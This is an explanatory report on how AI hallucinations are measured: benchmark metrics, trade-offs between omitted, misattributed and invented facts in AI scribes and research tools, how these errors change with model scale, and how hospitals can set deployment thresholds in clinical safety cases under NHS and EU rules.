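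$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among questions the model didn't get right.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first guesses wrongly 4 times and says "I don't know" 36 times, and the second does the reverse.

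| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong answers | 4 | 36 |
| Hallucination rate | 10% | 90% |
| Index | 56 | 24 |

Jackson and colleagues found a milder version of this contrast. Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort both had an accuracy of 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. They therefore gave about 39 and 49 wrong answers per hundred questions, and had index scores of about 0 and −10.

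The current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has 3,000 questions. It drops the ones that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest hallucination rates on it, at 4%.

GPT-6.2 Astra is second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, and its index of 67, the highest, implies that it gets about 12% wrong. It therefore gives wrong answers to about 12 of the 21 questions per hundred that it doesn't answer correctly, a hallucination rate of about 57%. By this measure, Claude Fable 5.2, the most knowledgeable model, looks far worse than Gemini 4 Argon, even though only about 13% of the answers Claude Fable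 5.2 gives are wrong.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because users never see its denominator, the questions the model didn't answer correctly. In the original results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, which means about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of 48% and an accuracy of 36%, or about 31 wrong for every 36 right. Someone who relied on the answers would have been misled more often by Haiku, despite its much lower hallucination rate. A model can also get a low rate just by declining to answer. On a later leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the very small MiniCPM5-1B as best on this measure, at 1%.

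A model's hallucination rate can even rise when it learns something. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy 10 points and the non-hallucination rate 5 points in its overall ranking of models. Suppose that, out of every hundred questions, Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one it had previously declined to answer. Its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its 12 wrong answers would be out of 20 questions it didn't answer correctly instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. It would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for hallucination. The index itself doesn't have this problem, since it divides by all the questions.

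The index has a different weakness. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested. They suggest that a future version could halve the penalty, which would lower the threshold for answering from 50% to 33%.

A model that invents fewer answers doesn't always give fewer correct ones. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the old questions, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. A developer can therefore reduce the trade-off between inventing and missing answers, as well as choose a balance between them.

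### What the test leaves out

AA-Omniscience tests short answers in English, given from memory. A scribe or a research tool works from a recording or a set of documents and writes at length, so a model's rate on this test may be a poor predictor of its rate in that work.

The bigger gap is that the test doesn't measure whether a model misses evidence it wasn't asked about. Each question asks for a specific fact, so the test measures whether a model declines to answer when asked. But an AI scribe that omits a patient's allergy has usually not been asked about it.

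The "hallucination rate" also mixes two types of error. One example that Jackson and colleagues give their grading model is a question about which county contained the farm in an Arkansas court case. The right answer is Faulkner County and the wrong one is Polk County. Polk County exists, so the wrong answer is a misattribution by the definitions used here.

### Facts without a confidence score

A system can assign confidence only to claims it has made or at least considered. Suppose an AI scribe writes a note with ten statements and is 99% sure of each. If the scribe is calibrated, a reader can expect about 0.1 false statements in the note. But the ten confidence figures would be the same whether the consultation contained ten relevant facts or fifteen, so the reader can't use them to detect omissions.

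To get a system's confidence that a note is complete, someone has to ask it a separate question, such as "Does this note record every allergy the patient mentioned?" Its answers may or may not be calibrated. To check, a tester would collect all the notes that the scribe called complete with 90% confidence and see whether about 90% of them were. This requires an independent list of the facts, which is expensive to produce and is also needed to check for omissions.

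A claim and its link to a source need separate confidence figures. A research tool can be 98% sure that a drug causes drowsiness, and be right, while citing a paper that never mentions drowsiness. In the phone consultation, the scribe might be 99% sure that someone has diabetes but only 60% sure that it is the patient. If it attaches the 99% figure to the sentence "the patient has diabetes", a reader will put too much trust in the identification of the patient, which is the part most likely to be wrong.

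Invented references can also have a different cause from invented birthdays. Kalai and colleagues note that most publications appear many times in training data, so the argument about birthdays predicts few invented references. Yet models have been notorious for them. The researchers suspect that neural networks store lists of titles poorly. A model that is cautious about rare facts may therefore still invent references.

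Two newer tests make it harder to trade one error for another. MLCR-AA, run by Artificial Analysis, has 60 questions about long medical records, and an answer passes only if it is complete and nothing in it contradicts the record. In Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal tasks, work must meet every criterion, and any material hallucination reduces its score to zero. A model can't pass either test by saying very little. But each test reports one headline pass rate, which doesn't show whether the failures were omissions or inventions.

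Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good trade-off between inventions and omissions either. Suppose two scribes each consider 100 claims, of which 90 are true. The first is 90% sure of every claim, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it can only keep them all, with 10 inventions, or drop them all, with 90 omissions. The second is also calibrated, but it is 95% sure of 80 claims and 70% sure of the other 20. If it drops those 20, it makes 4 inventions and 14 omissions. The second scribe has this option because its confidence helps separate true claims from false ones.

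### One limit for each type

If a hospital wants to hold inventions below a fixed limit, it needs to turn confidence scores into a cut-off. One way is conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022. The scores don't have to be calibrated. The method works for an AI scribe as follows:

1. The hospital chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each note. For inventions, the loss could be 1 if the note contains any invented fact and 0 if it contains none. Raising the cut-off must never increase this loss.
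2. It collects n consultations like the ones the scribe will handle, and has people establish which facts are real.
3. For each possible cut-off λ, it removes every fact with a confidence below λ from the draft notes and adds up the losses.
4. It picks the lowest cut-off that satisfies

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + L_2(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where α is the limit. The scribe then uses this cut-off for new consultations.

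The extra 1 stands for the next note, which counts as having the worst possible loss because nobody has checked it. If the next consultation is drawn from the same population as the others, any of the n + 1 notes is equally likely to be the new one, and the new note's expected loss can't exceed α.

With 199 consultations and a limit of 5%, the sum of the losses plus 1 can be at most 10, so the cut-off must leave no more than 9 notes with an invention. With fewer than 19 consultations, even having no notes with an invention isn't enough to meet the limit.

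The guarantee holds only on average, so the scribe can invent far more often for patients with strong accents as long as it invents less for the rest. The guarantee also depends on new consultations resembling the old ones, so a new clinic or a software update can invalidate it.

### Two limits that conflict

The hospital can do the same for omissions, with the share of relevant facts missing from each note as the loss. Raising the cut-off increases this loss, so the formula now gives the highest acceptable cut-off instead of the lowest. These invented figures show what can happen with 199 consultations:

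| Cut-off | Notes with an invention | Average share of facts missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30 | 4% |
| 0.70 | 16 | 7% |
| 0.80 | 12 | 9% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 13% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 20% |

Limiting inventions to 5% requires a cut-off of at least 0.90, while limiting omissions to 10% requires one of at most 0.80, so the hospital can meet either limit but not both. It could raise the omission limit to 15% and use 0.90, or raise the invention limit to 7% and use 0.80. A single limit on all errors would hide this conflict, since some cut-off always gives the lowest total.

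Some limits can't be met at any cut-off. If the scribe never identifies 3% of the relevant facts, perhaps because it transcribed them incorrectly, even a cut-off of zero can't reduce omissions to 2%.

A limit on misattribution makes the problem harder. The scribe would need a second score, for how likely it is that a fact belongs to the right person, with its own cut-off. Leaving out the diabetes because it is unclear who has it adds an omission, so omissions from both cut-offs count towards the same limit. If the first cut-off removes 6% of the relevant facts and the second another 5%, the note breaks a 10% limit, although neither cut-off would do so alone. The scribe could keep some of these facts by writing "diabetes mentioned, unclear whether patient or mother".

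Human review is another way to meet both limits, much like Chow's rejection of characters. The scribe in the table could include facts scoring at least 0.90, leave out those below 0.80, and ask the clinician about the ones in between. If the clinician answers correctly, both limits hold. The hospital can then work out how much review it needs to pay for by counting the facts between the two cut-offs. A scribe with better scores would need less review.

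## Which type grows and which shrinks with scale

The right cut-offs depend on the model inside the scribe, and vendors replace their models often. A hospital can't assume that a larger model will make fewer errors of every type and pass its existing limits, because a model can be "larger" in several ways that affect the types of error differently. It can have more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), write more reasoning before it answers, read longer documents, run more searches, or belong to a newer generation.

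### Rates and shares

A type of error can become rarer and still make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Suppose an old AI scribe makes 20 omissions and 5 inventions per hundred notes, and its replacement makes 8 omissions and 4 inventions. Inventions have fallen by a fifth, but their share of all errors has risen from 20% to 33%.

The formula for uncaught harm uses the number of errors of each type, so the new scribe is safer if harm grades and catch rates stay the same. The higher share of inventions is useful for deciding which checks to buy next, but it isn't evidence that inventions have become a bigger danger. Some papers that describe errors as growing with scale are partly describing a share or a ratio.

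### More parameters

Larger models recall more facts, but they aren't reliably better at declining to guess. Jackson and colleagues compared the sizes of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with their results on AA-Omniscience. Accuracy rose with size, but the hallucination rate (the share of wrong answers among questions a model doesn't get right) did not consistently fall. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, scored better on the benchmark's index than some larger models.

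If accuracy rises, a model gives fewer wrong answers even when its hallucination rate stays the same. At a rate of 60%, a model that gets 20 of 100 questions right answers 48 of the other 80 wrongly, while one that gets 40 right answers 36 of the other 60 wrongly.

A model working from documents can also be good at finding facts but bad at resisting invention. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026), of the company Kamiwaza AI, filled a database with fictional facts, used templates to turn it into documents, and questioned 35 open-weight models about them. Some questions had answers in the documents. Others asked about things the documents never mention, and Roig counted any specific answer to these as an invention.

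With 32,000 tokens of documents, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered 67% of the questions about single documents correctly, the 70B version 90% and the 405B version 95%. But the share of unanswerable questions to which they invented answers rose from 40% for the 8B version to 50% for the 70B, then fell to 27% for the 405B. The best model, GLM 4.5, invented answers to 1.19%. Roig concludes that a model's family predicts invention better than its size does, which suggests that training matters more than size.

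Larger models usually leave less out of summaries. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had 28 models summarise 1,800 conversations, from short chats to long meetings and film scripts. Gemini 3 Pro listed the key facts in each conversation, and four of the researchers reviewed those it later marked as doubtful. DeepSeek-V3.2 then checked each summary for missing key facts and for claims the conversation didn't support. Unsupported claims can be misattributions as well as inventions.

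The share of key facts missed fell from 35% for GPT-5 nano to 26% for GPT-5 mini and 18% for the full GPT-5, and the share of unsupported facts fell from 6.9% to 4.2% to 3.6%. But the full GPT-4.1 did no better than GPT-4.1 mini on either measure.

Size also helps more with some inventions than with others. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests, most of which nobody could fulfil as written. Some were mathematically impossible, such as an exact count of the different items in a stream, however many there are, using a fixed amount of memory. Others named something plausible that doesn't exist, such as a JavaScript package called "dotenv-vault-lite". A good response would point out the problem. The table shows how often the models wrote baseless code instead:

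| Model size | Impossible requests | Plausible things that don't exist | JavaScript and Rust packages that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and above | 32% | 61% | 85% |

A model can probably learn from textbooks why a task is impossible and apply the reason to new requests. But it can't tell from a well-formed package name whether the package exists, so without a search tool it would need to have memorised the list of real packages.

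The trend for plausible requests is weak (p = 0.059), and it isn't purely an effect of size, because the twelve smaller models ran at reduced numerical precision. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The 120B version accepted slightly fewer impossible requests than the 20B version (26% against 30%) but about as many plausible ones (80% against 79%). One large model, MiniMax-M3, did much better, accepting only 31% of the plausible requests.

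The fabrications that larger models reduce least may be among the easiest to catch, because a program can look up a package in a public registry, just as it can look up a scientific paper. Lookups won't catch everything, though. In 18% of the baseless responses about plausible things, the code would run, and the false claim was only in a name, comment or explanation.

### Confident errors in larger models

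Two papers argue that some errors get worse as models grow. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen and Llama models 3,000 short factual questions and recorded the probability each model gave to every possible first token of its answer. They call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the model gave a total probability of at least 20% to tokens that could begin the right answer.

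| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Share of wrong answers | Failures with a wrong first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 | 16% | 81 |
| Qwen 72B | 1,908 | 777 | 41% | 114 |
| Llama 1B | 2,559 | 401 | 16% | 84 |
| Llama 70B | 1,659 | 780 | 47% | 170 |

The share of commitment failures rose partly because the larger models gave fewer wrong answers. But the number of these failures also rose, by 72% for Qwen and 95% for Llama.

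However, this measure may overcount failures in which the model had the right answer available. About four fifths of the failures started with a token that fits the right answer and then went wrong, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability on "Adam" may have come from "Adam Levine", so it doesn't show that the model had the right answer available. The researchers also marked an answer wrong if it didn't contain a listed form of the right one, so some of these failures could be correct answers worded differently.

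The last column leaves these cases out. Its numbers also rise from the smallest model to the largest, but not steadily. Qwen 9B had 128 such failures and Llama 8B had 178, more than the largest model in either family.

Larger models do seem to make these errors with more confidence. When the first token was wrong, its average probability rose from 31% to 57% between the smallest and largest Qwen models, and from 33% to 49% for Llama. It stayed near 30% in versions without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Yeom and colleagues therefore attribute the rise to the combination of size and instruction tuning. If the same happens in a scribe, a confidence cut-off that filtered out most of an old model's inventions could let more of a new model's through.

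The other paper, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), is about long answers written from memory. Chakrabarti used Claude with web search to check each claim, then estimated how the rate of unsupported claims changed from the start of an answer to the end. These are the results for Qwen3 models on one of three sets of questions. The last column combines the other two, so it is approximate.

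| Model size | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | Implied rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| 1.7B | 38% | 49% | 57% |
| 4B | 27% | 87% | 49% |
| 8B | 21% | 97% | 42% |
| 14B | 19% | 82% | 34% |
| 32B | 11% | 153% | 28% |

By this calculation, each larger model has a lower error rate at both the start and the end. Chakrabarti concludes from the larger relative rise that bigger models are less reliable, but the relative rise is so large for the 32B model mainly because it starts from a low rate. In percentage points, the rate rises by about 9 for the smallest model and by 15 to 23 for the others, with no steady trend. Over whole answers, the share of supported claims was 37% for the smallest model and 75% for the largest.

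The same applies to errors that follow one another. In the 0.6B model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8B model, it was 1.71 times as likely. But the rate of unsupported claims after a supported one fell from 74% in the smaller model to 29% in the larger, so the rate after an unsupported one must also have fallen, from about 80% to about 50%.

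The paper is more useful as a guide to where errors occur. Someone with time to check only half of a long answer from a large model should probably choose the second half. That advice may not apply to clinical notes, since Chakrabarti didn't study answers based on source documents.

### More reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The study by Zhou and colleagues includes five pairs of closely related models, each with one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 is the reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-V3, and each of the other four pairs consists of two versions of the same model.

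| Model | Key facts missed, without and with reasoning | Unsupported facts, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 39.9% → 28.3% | 3.8% → 4.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.2% → 31.1% | 4.7% → 6.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 42.7% → 38.3% | 4.5% → 4.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.8% → 40.0% | 5.8% → 6.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.1% → 43.2% | 7.1% → 7.4% |

The paper gives R1's share of supported facts as 95.7% in the text but 95.3% in a table. R1's scores for the six kinds of conversation average 95.7%, so the table here uses that figure.

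Reasoning reduced omissions in all five pairs. Longer output alone is unlikely to explain the reduction, because a larger share of the reasoning models' sentences also contained a key fact.

The evidence that reasoning increases unsupported facts is weaker. The differences are at most 1.4 percentage points, and the model that checked the facts had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported facts) of only 87% against human labels. Reasoning greatly reduced omissions, but it clearly didn't do the same for unsupported facts.

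The conversations had about 15 key facts each, and the summaries averaged about 22 facts. In summaries of that length, V3 would miss about 6.1 key facts and add 0.8 unsupported ones, while R1 would miss 4.3 and add 0.9. R1 would make about a quarter fewer errors in total, but unsupported facts would make up 18% of its errors, compared with 12% of V3's.

More reasoning doesn't always produce a better answer. GPT-5 nano wrote more reasoning than any other model in the study, yet 6.9% of its facts were unsupported. In the code study by Dasu and colleagues, MiniMax-M3 was the best at resisting plausible inventions, but it used up its output limit before answering 28 of 361 requests, including 8 ordinary ones it could have fulfilled.

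### Longer documents

Roig also tested whether models invent more when they have more to read. All 35 models answered questions about 32,000 tokens of documents (32K), 26 about 128K and 11 about 200K. These are some of the rates at which they invented answers to questions that had none:

| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
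| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.30% | 29.79% | 26.02% |

Each figure is the model's lowest rate across four settings of temperature, which controls how random its output is. A user who hasn't tuned the temperature should expect somewhat higher rates.

Every model tested at 200K invented answers to more than 10% of these questions. The five models with the lowest rates at 32K, including GLM 4.5, were not tested at 200K, so the study doesn't show that the best models go from about 1% to over 10%. Of the 26 models tested at both 32K and 128K, 19 invented more answers at 128K. All 11 tested at both 32K and 200K invented more at 200K, though for Qwen3 4B the difference was tiny.

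Models also missed more of the information in the documents. Between 32K and 200K tokens of context, Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy fell from 93% to 82% on questions about single documents, and from 93% to 61% on questions that combine several documents, such as counts and totals. A wrong total can also come from bad arithmetic, so the second drop overstates the rise in missed evidence.

Summaries show a different pattern. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o missed 26% of the key facts when summarizing everyday chats, which averaged 215 tokens, and 64% when summarizing meetings, which averaged about 10,000. But the share of unsupported facts in its summaries fell from 6.1% for chats to 2.4% for meetings, and all 28 models had a lower share for meetings.

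Meetings and chats differ in more than length, so this doesn't show that longer inputs prevent invention. The task probably matters too. Roig's questions ask for a specific fact that doesn't exist, whereas a summary doesn't have to include any particular fact. A long record may therefore raise the risk of invention more for a scribe that has to fill in every field of a form than for one that writes free text.

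Length doesn't always increase omissions either. GPT-5 missed 18% of the key facts in chats and 19% in meetings.

### Deeper searches

A research agent finds its own documents, so its report can change with the number of searches it runs. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC (2026) had 14 models write reports with web citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited claims.

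A judge model failed a claim if the page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. The failures therefore mix misattributions with inventions. When a citation followed several uncited sentences, the program also applied it to all of them, including any that the citation wasn't meant to support.

The researchers then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, for two models. For GPT-5.4, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% with a limit of 2 calls to 45.9% with 10 and 16.7% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% to 74.4% and then 57.9%. The average fall was 42 percentage points, which the paper reports as 42%.

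The samples may have been very small. The main results don't include the number of claims checked at each depth, but Claude's three scores at 10 calls (92.3%, 92.3% and 74.4%) match 36, 36 and 29 out of 39. With 39 independent claims, the margin of error on the last figure would be about 14 points. GPT-5.4's fall is probably too large to be due to chance, but this is less certain for Claude's. The rule about uncited sentences could also explain part of the trend if deeper searches led to longer passages between citations.

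More than 92% of links worked at every depth, so deeper searches didn't produce many more invented web addresses. As searches got deeper, citations more often led to real, relevant pages that didn't support the claims, which looks more like misattribution than fabrication.

Onweller and colleagues had no list of facts that each report should contain, so they couldn't measure whether deeper searches missed fewer of them. Finding more evidence is the main reason to search more. A report with 40 supported claims out of 100 may be more useful than one with 8 out of 10 if somebody can remove the 60 unsupported claims. A limit based only on the share of supported claims would always favor the second report.

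### Newer versions

A newer version of a product often changes several of these things at once, and the results are inconsistent. In Roig's test at 32K, DeepSeek V3 invented answers to 26.5% of the unanswerable questions and V3.1 to 6.4%. But GLM's rate rose from 1.2% for version 4.5 to 7.0% for 4.6 and 16.3% for 4.7.

The citation results are just as mixed. The share of unsupported claims rose from 23% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 46% for Opus 4.6, and from 41% for GPT-5.2 to 52% for GPT-5.4, but fell from 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 41% for Sonnet 4.6. In the conversation summaries, GPT-4.1 and the older GPT-4o both missed about 40% of key facts, and GPT-4.1 included slightly more unsupported facts.

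The clearest recent improvement is on AA-Omniscience, where the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. No late-2026 results have been found so far for the newest models on the summary, document, citation or code tests.

### Error types by kind of scale

In this table, a dash means that none of the studies measured the type separately.

| Kind of scale | Missed evidence | Misattributed evidence | Invented evidence |
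|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters | Usually falls (moderate evidence) | – | Falls unevenly, and varies more by model family (moderate) |
| More reasoning | Falls (fairly strong) | – | Little change, but measured together with misattribution (moderate) |
| Longer documents | Usually rises (moderate) | – | Rises when a question has no answer (fairly strong), but apparently not in summaries (weak) |
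| Deeper searches | – | Probably rises (weak) | No clear rise in invented addresses (weak) |
| Newer versions | Little change in one comparison (weak) | Mixed, and measured together with invention (weak) | Mixed (moderate) |

The evidence on parameters is the hardest to apply to today's leading systems. Their developers don't publish parameter counts, so most comparisons of size use open-weight models. The largest open-weight model in the code study has 671 billion parameters. The larger models in the GPT-5 family did better, but how much larger they are isn't public. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so the error rates they report are probably a poor guide to those models.

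Knowing more still seems to be different from guessing less. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience but a much higher hallucination rate than Gemini 4 Argon. So a buyer can't tell whether a new model will make up fewer answers just from knowing that it is more capable.

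## Setting a deployment threshold in a safety case

A hospital that can't judge a new AI scribe by its size or general ability has to test it and decide how many errors are too many. That limit is a deployment threshold, and it usually appears in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster.

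### From claim to evidence

A safety case starts with a claim that names the system, its use and any conditions. For an AI scribe, the claim might be that it is acceptably safe for drafting notes of routine outpatient visits, provided a clinician approves each note. The argument divides this claim into smaller, testable ones.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The scribe rarely leaves out important facts | Test consultations with a list of facts fixed in advance | The list is incomplete |
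| It rarely attaches a fact to the wrong person | Test consultations that mention relatives or include several speakers | The tests have only one patient and one doctor |
| It rarely records things that never happened | A comparison of every statement with the recording | The checker accepts anything plausible |
| Clinicians correct enough of the remaining errors | Notes with planted errors, mixed into normal work | Clinicians know which notes are tests |

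A safety case based on a single error rate would merge the first three rows. That makes the fourth row harder to support, because the share of all errors that clinicians catch depends on the mix of error types. If they catch most inventions and few omissions, a catch rate measured on one scribe's notes won't hold for a scribe whose errors are mostly omissions.

"Rarely" and "enough" also need numbers, and the rules for clinical software mostly leave those to somebody else.

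### Hazard logs in the NHS

England's health service has two safety standards for its software. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use their products. The current versions date from 2018.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to complete a DCB0160 safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring plan. It lists missing critical information and incorrect information as separate hazards, and warns that a scribe could mistake a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis. It says buyers should ask the supplier for evidence on the product's rate of errors and omissions, but sets no numerical limit for either.

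A hazard log lists what could go wrong. For each hazard, the safety assessment in the NHS's *Core Information Standard* covers how often it might happen, its main causes, its likely effect on patients and what would reduce the risk. The NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, which covers referrals from the NHS phone line, has a published safety case with five levels of likelihood and five of severity. Together they determine a risk score:

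| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Somebody must remove the hazard or add controls |
| 3 | Undesirable, and acceptable only if further reduction is impractical |
| 2 | Acceptable if further reduction is impractical or not worth its cost |
| 1 | Acceptable with no further action |

In its guidance for the same standard, the NHS advises suppliers and hospitals to aim for a score of 2 or better.

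Severity depends partly on how many patients a hazard affects. One patient's death is "major", and several deaths are "catastrophic". A scribe that occasionally drops an allergy might therefore get a lower severity level than a software update that drops allergies from every note.

The likelihood levels are too vague to serve as a threshold. "Low" means that a hazard "could occur but in the great majority of occasions will not". A scribe that leaves an important fact out of 2% of its notes fits that description, and so does one that does so in 6%, so both would get the same score in the log. The log is useful for making somebody think about each hazard, but the hospital still has to set a measured limit for each one.

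The *Clinical safety case report* from Concentric, a British health software company, scores each hazard by the severity and likelihood of harm with existing controls in place. This is close to the idea of uncaught harm. No published AI safety case found so far sets separate limits for missed, misattributed and invented evidence. NHS England had planned to publish templates for hazard logs and safety cases in early 2026, and now says more guidance on scribes will appear throughout 2026 and 2027.

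### Which scribes count as medical devices

Medical device manufacturers commonly follow another standard, ISO 14971. They decide in advance which risks are acceptable, estimate the severity and probability of each harm, reduce the risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 14971 describes this process but lets the manufacturer set the acceptable level, so it doesn't favour either a single error rate or separate limits for different types of error.

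Many British AI scribes no longer fall under the medical device rules. NHS England's guidance had treated scribes that summarise as probable medical devices, and its supplier registry required at least the lowest class of registration. In July, the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, stated in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) that a scribe is not a device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. It becomes one if it suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself. A scribe that only transcribes or summarises also becomes a device if its manufacturer advertises that it guides diagnosis and improves patient outcomes.

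Which rules apply to a product depends on its intended purpose, not on the number or type of its errors. An inaccurate summariser can therefore be exempt from rules that apply to an accurate program that suggests diagnoses.

The RCP, a professional body for physicians, objected that these tools interpret and prioritise what people say as well as transcribing it. Other critics quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* argue that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, confirms that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving what a scribe writes.

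For a scribe that only summarises, the main protections now are that review and the two software standards. Neither is very strong. NHS England acknowledges in its own review that the standards don't adequately address the risks of AI. A study described by BMJ Group (2026) concluded that NHS organisations are "systematically failing to comply" with the digital safety standards, so a hospital may not have a proper safety case in which to set a threshold.

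### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a threshold. Article 9 requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to automation bias and overriding its output. None of these articles sets a maximum error rate or distinguishes omissions from inventions.

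The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed sensitive uses, such as helping judges research the law, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The later date applies to a scribe if EU law treats it as a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment.

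Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Multiplying scores

NHS-style hazard logs have no separate score for how easy an error is to notice. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineering method that hospitals also use, adds one. A team lists the ways a process could fail and scores each for severity, occurrence and detection, often from 1 to 10. A high detection score means that the failure is hard to notice. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the highest numbers first.

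This looks like the formula for uncaught harm, but the scores are ordinal, as harm grades usually are, so their product can badly misrepresent the risk. Suppose two failures are equally severe:

| | Failure X | Failure Y |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence score | 4 | 2 |
| What it stands for | 100 errors per 10,000 notes | 1 error per 10,000 notes |
| Detection score | 2 | 4 |
| What it stands for | 10% uncaught | 80% uncaught |
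| Occurrence × detection | 8 | 8 |
| Uncaught errors per 10,000 notes | 10 | 0.8 |

The two failures get the same priority, although X lets through more than twelve times as many errors. In 2019 a joint handbook from the American and German car industries replaced the multiplied score with a lookup table that gives the most weight to severity.

*CareGuardAI* (2026), a system that checks a medical chatbot's replies, also avoids multiplying. It scores clinical safety from 1 to 5 on a scale adapted from ISO 14971, and scores hallucination risk separately. The hallucination score is the higher of two subscores, one for wrong or unsupported facts and one for faulty reasoning. Taking the higher subscore only requires the two scales to match; a 4 need not be twice as bad as a 2.

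A hospital can avoid much of the problem by using measured error counts and catch rates. The harm grade is still a judgement, so the hospital should check whether a different grade would change its decision.

### Two systems with 100 errors each

In a hypothetical example, systems A and B each make 100 errors per 1,000 documents, and harm grades range from 0 to 1.

| | Missed | Misattributed | Invented |
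|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by system A | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors by system B | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Mean harm grade | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Catch rate | 20% | 40% | 90% |

If nobody checks the documents, A leaves 60 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.4 = 26 units of harm, and B leaves 34. Checking reverses the order:

$$A: \; 60 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 + 20 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 + 20 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 14.0$$

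$$B: \; 20 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 + 20 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 + 60 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 9.2$$

B gains more from checking because most of its errors are inventions, which the check usually catches. Three possible rules lead to three different decisions:

| Rule | Limit per 1,000 documents | Admitted without checking | Admitted with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 errors | Both | Both |
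| Per type | 70 missed, 30 misattributed, 30 invented | A | A |
| Uncaught harm | 12 units | Neither | B |

No limit on total errors can separate the systems. The limits per type are strictest where the harm grades are highest, but they were set without accounting for the check. With checking, they admit the more harmful system.

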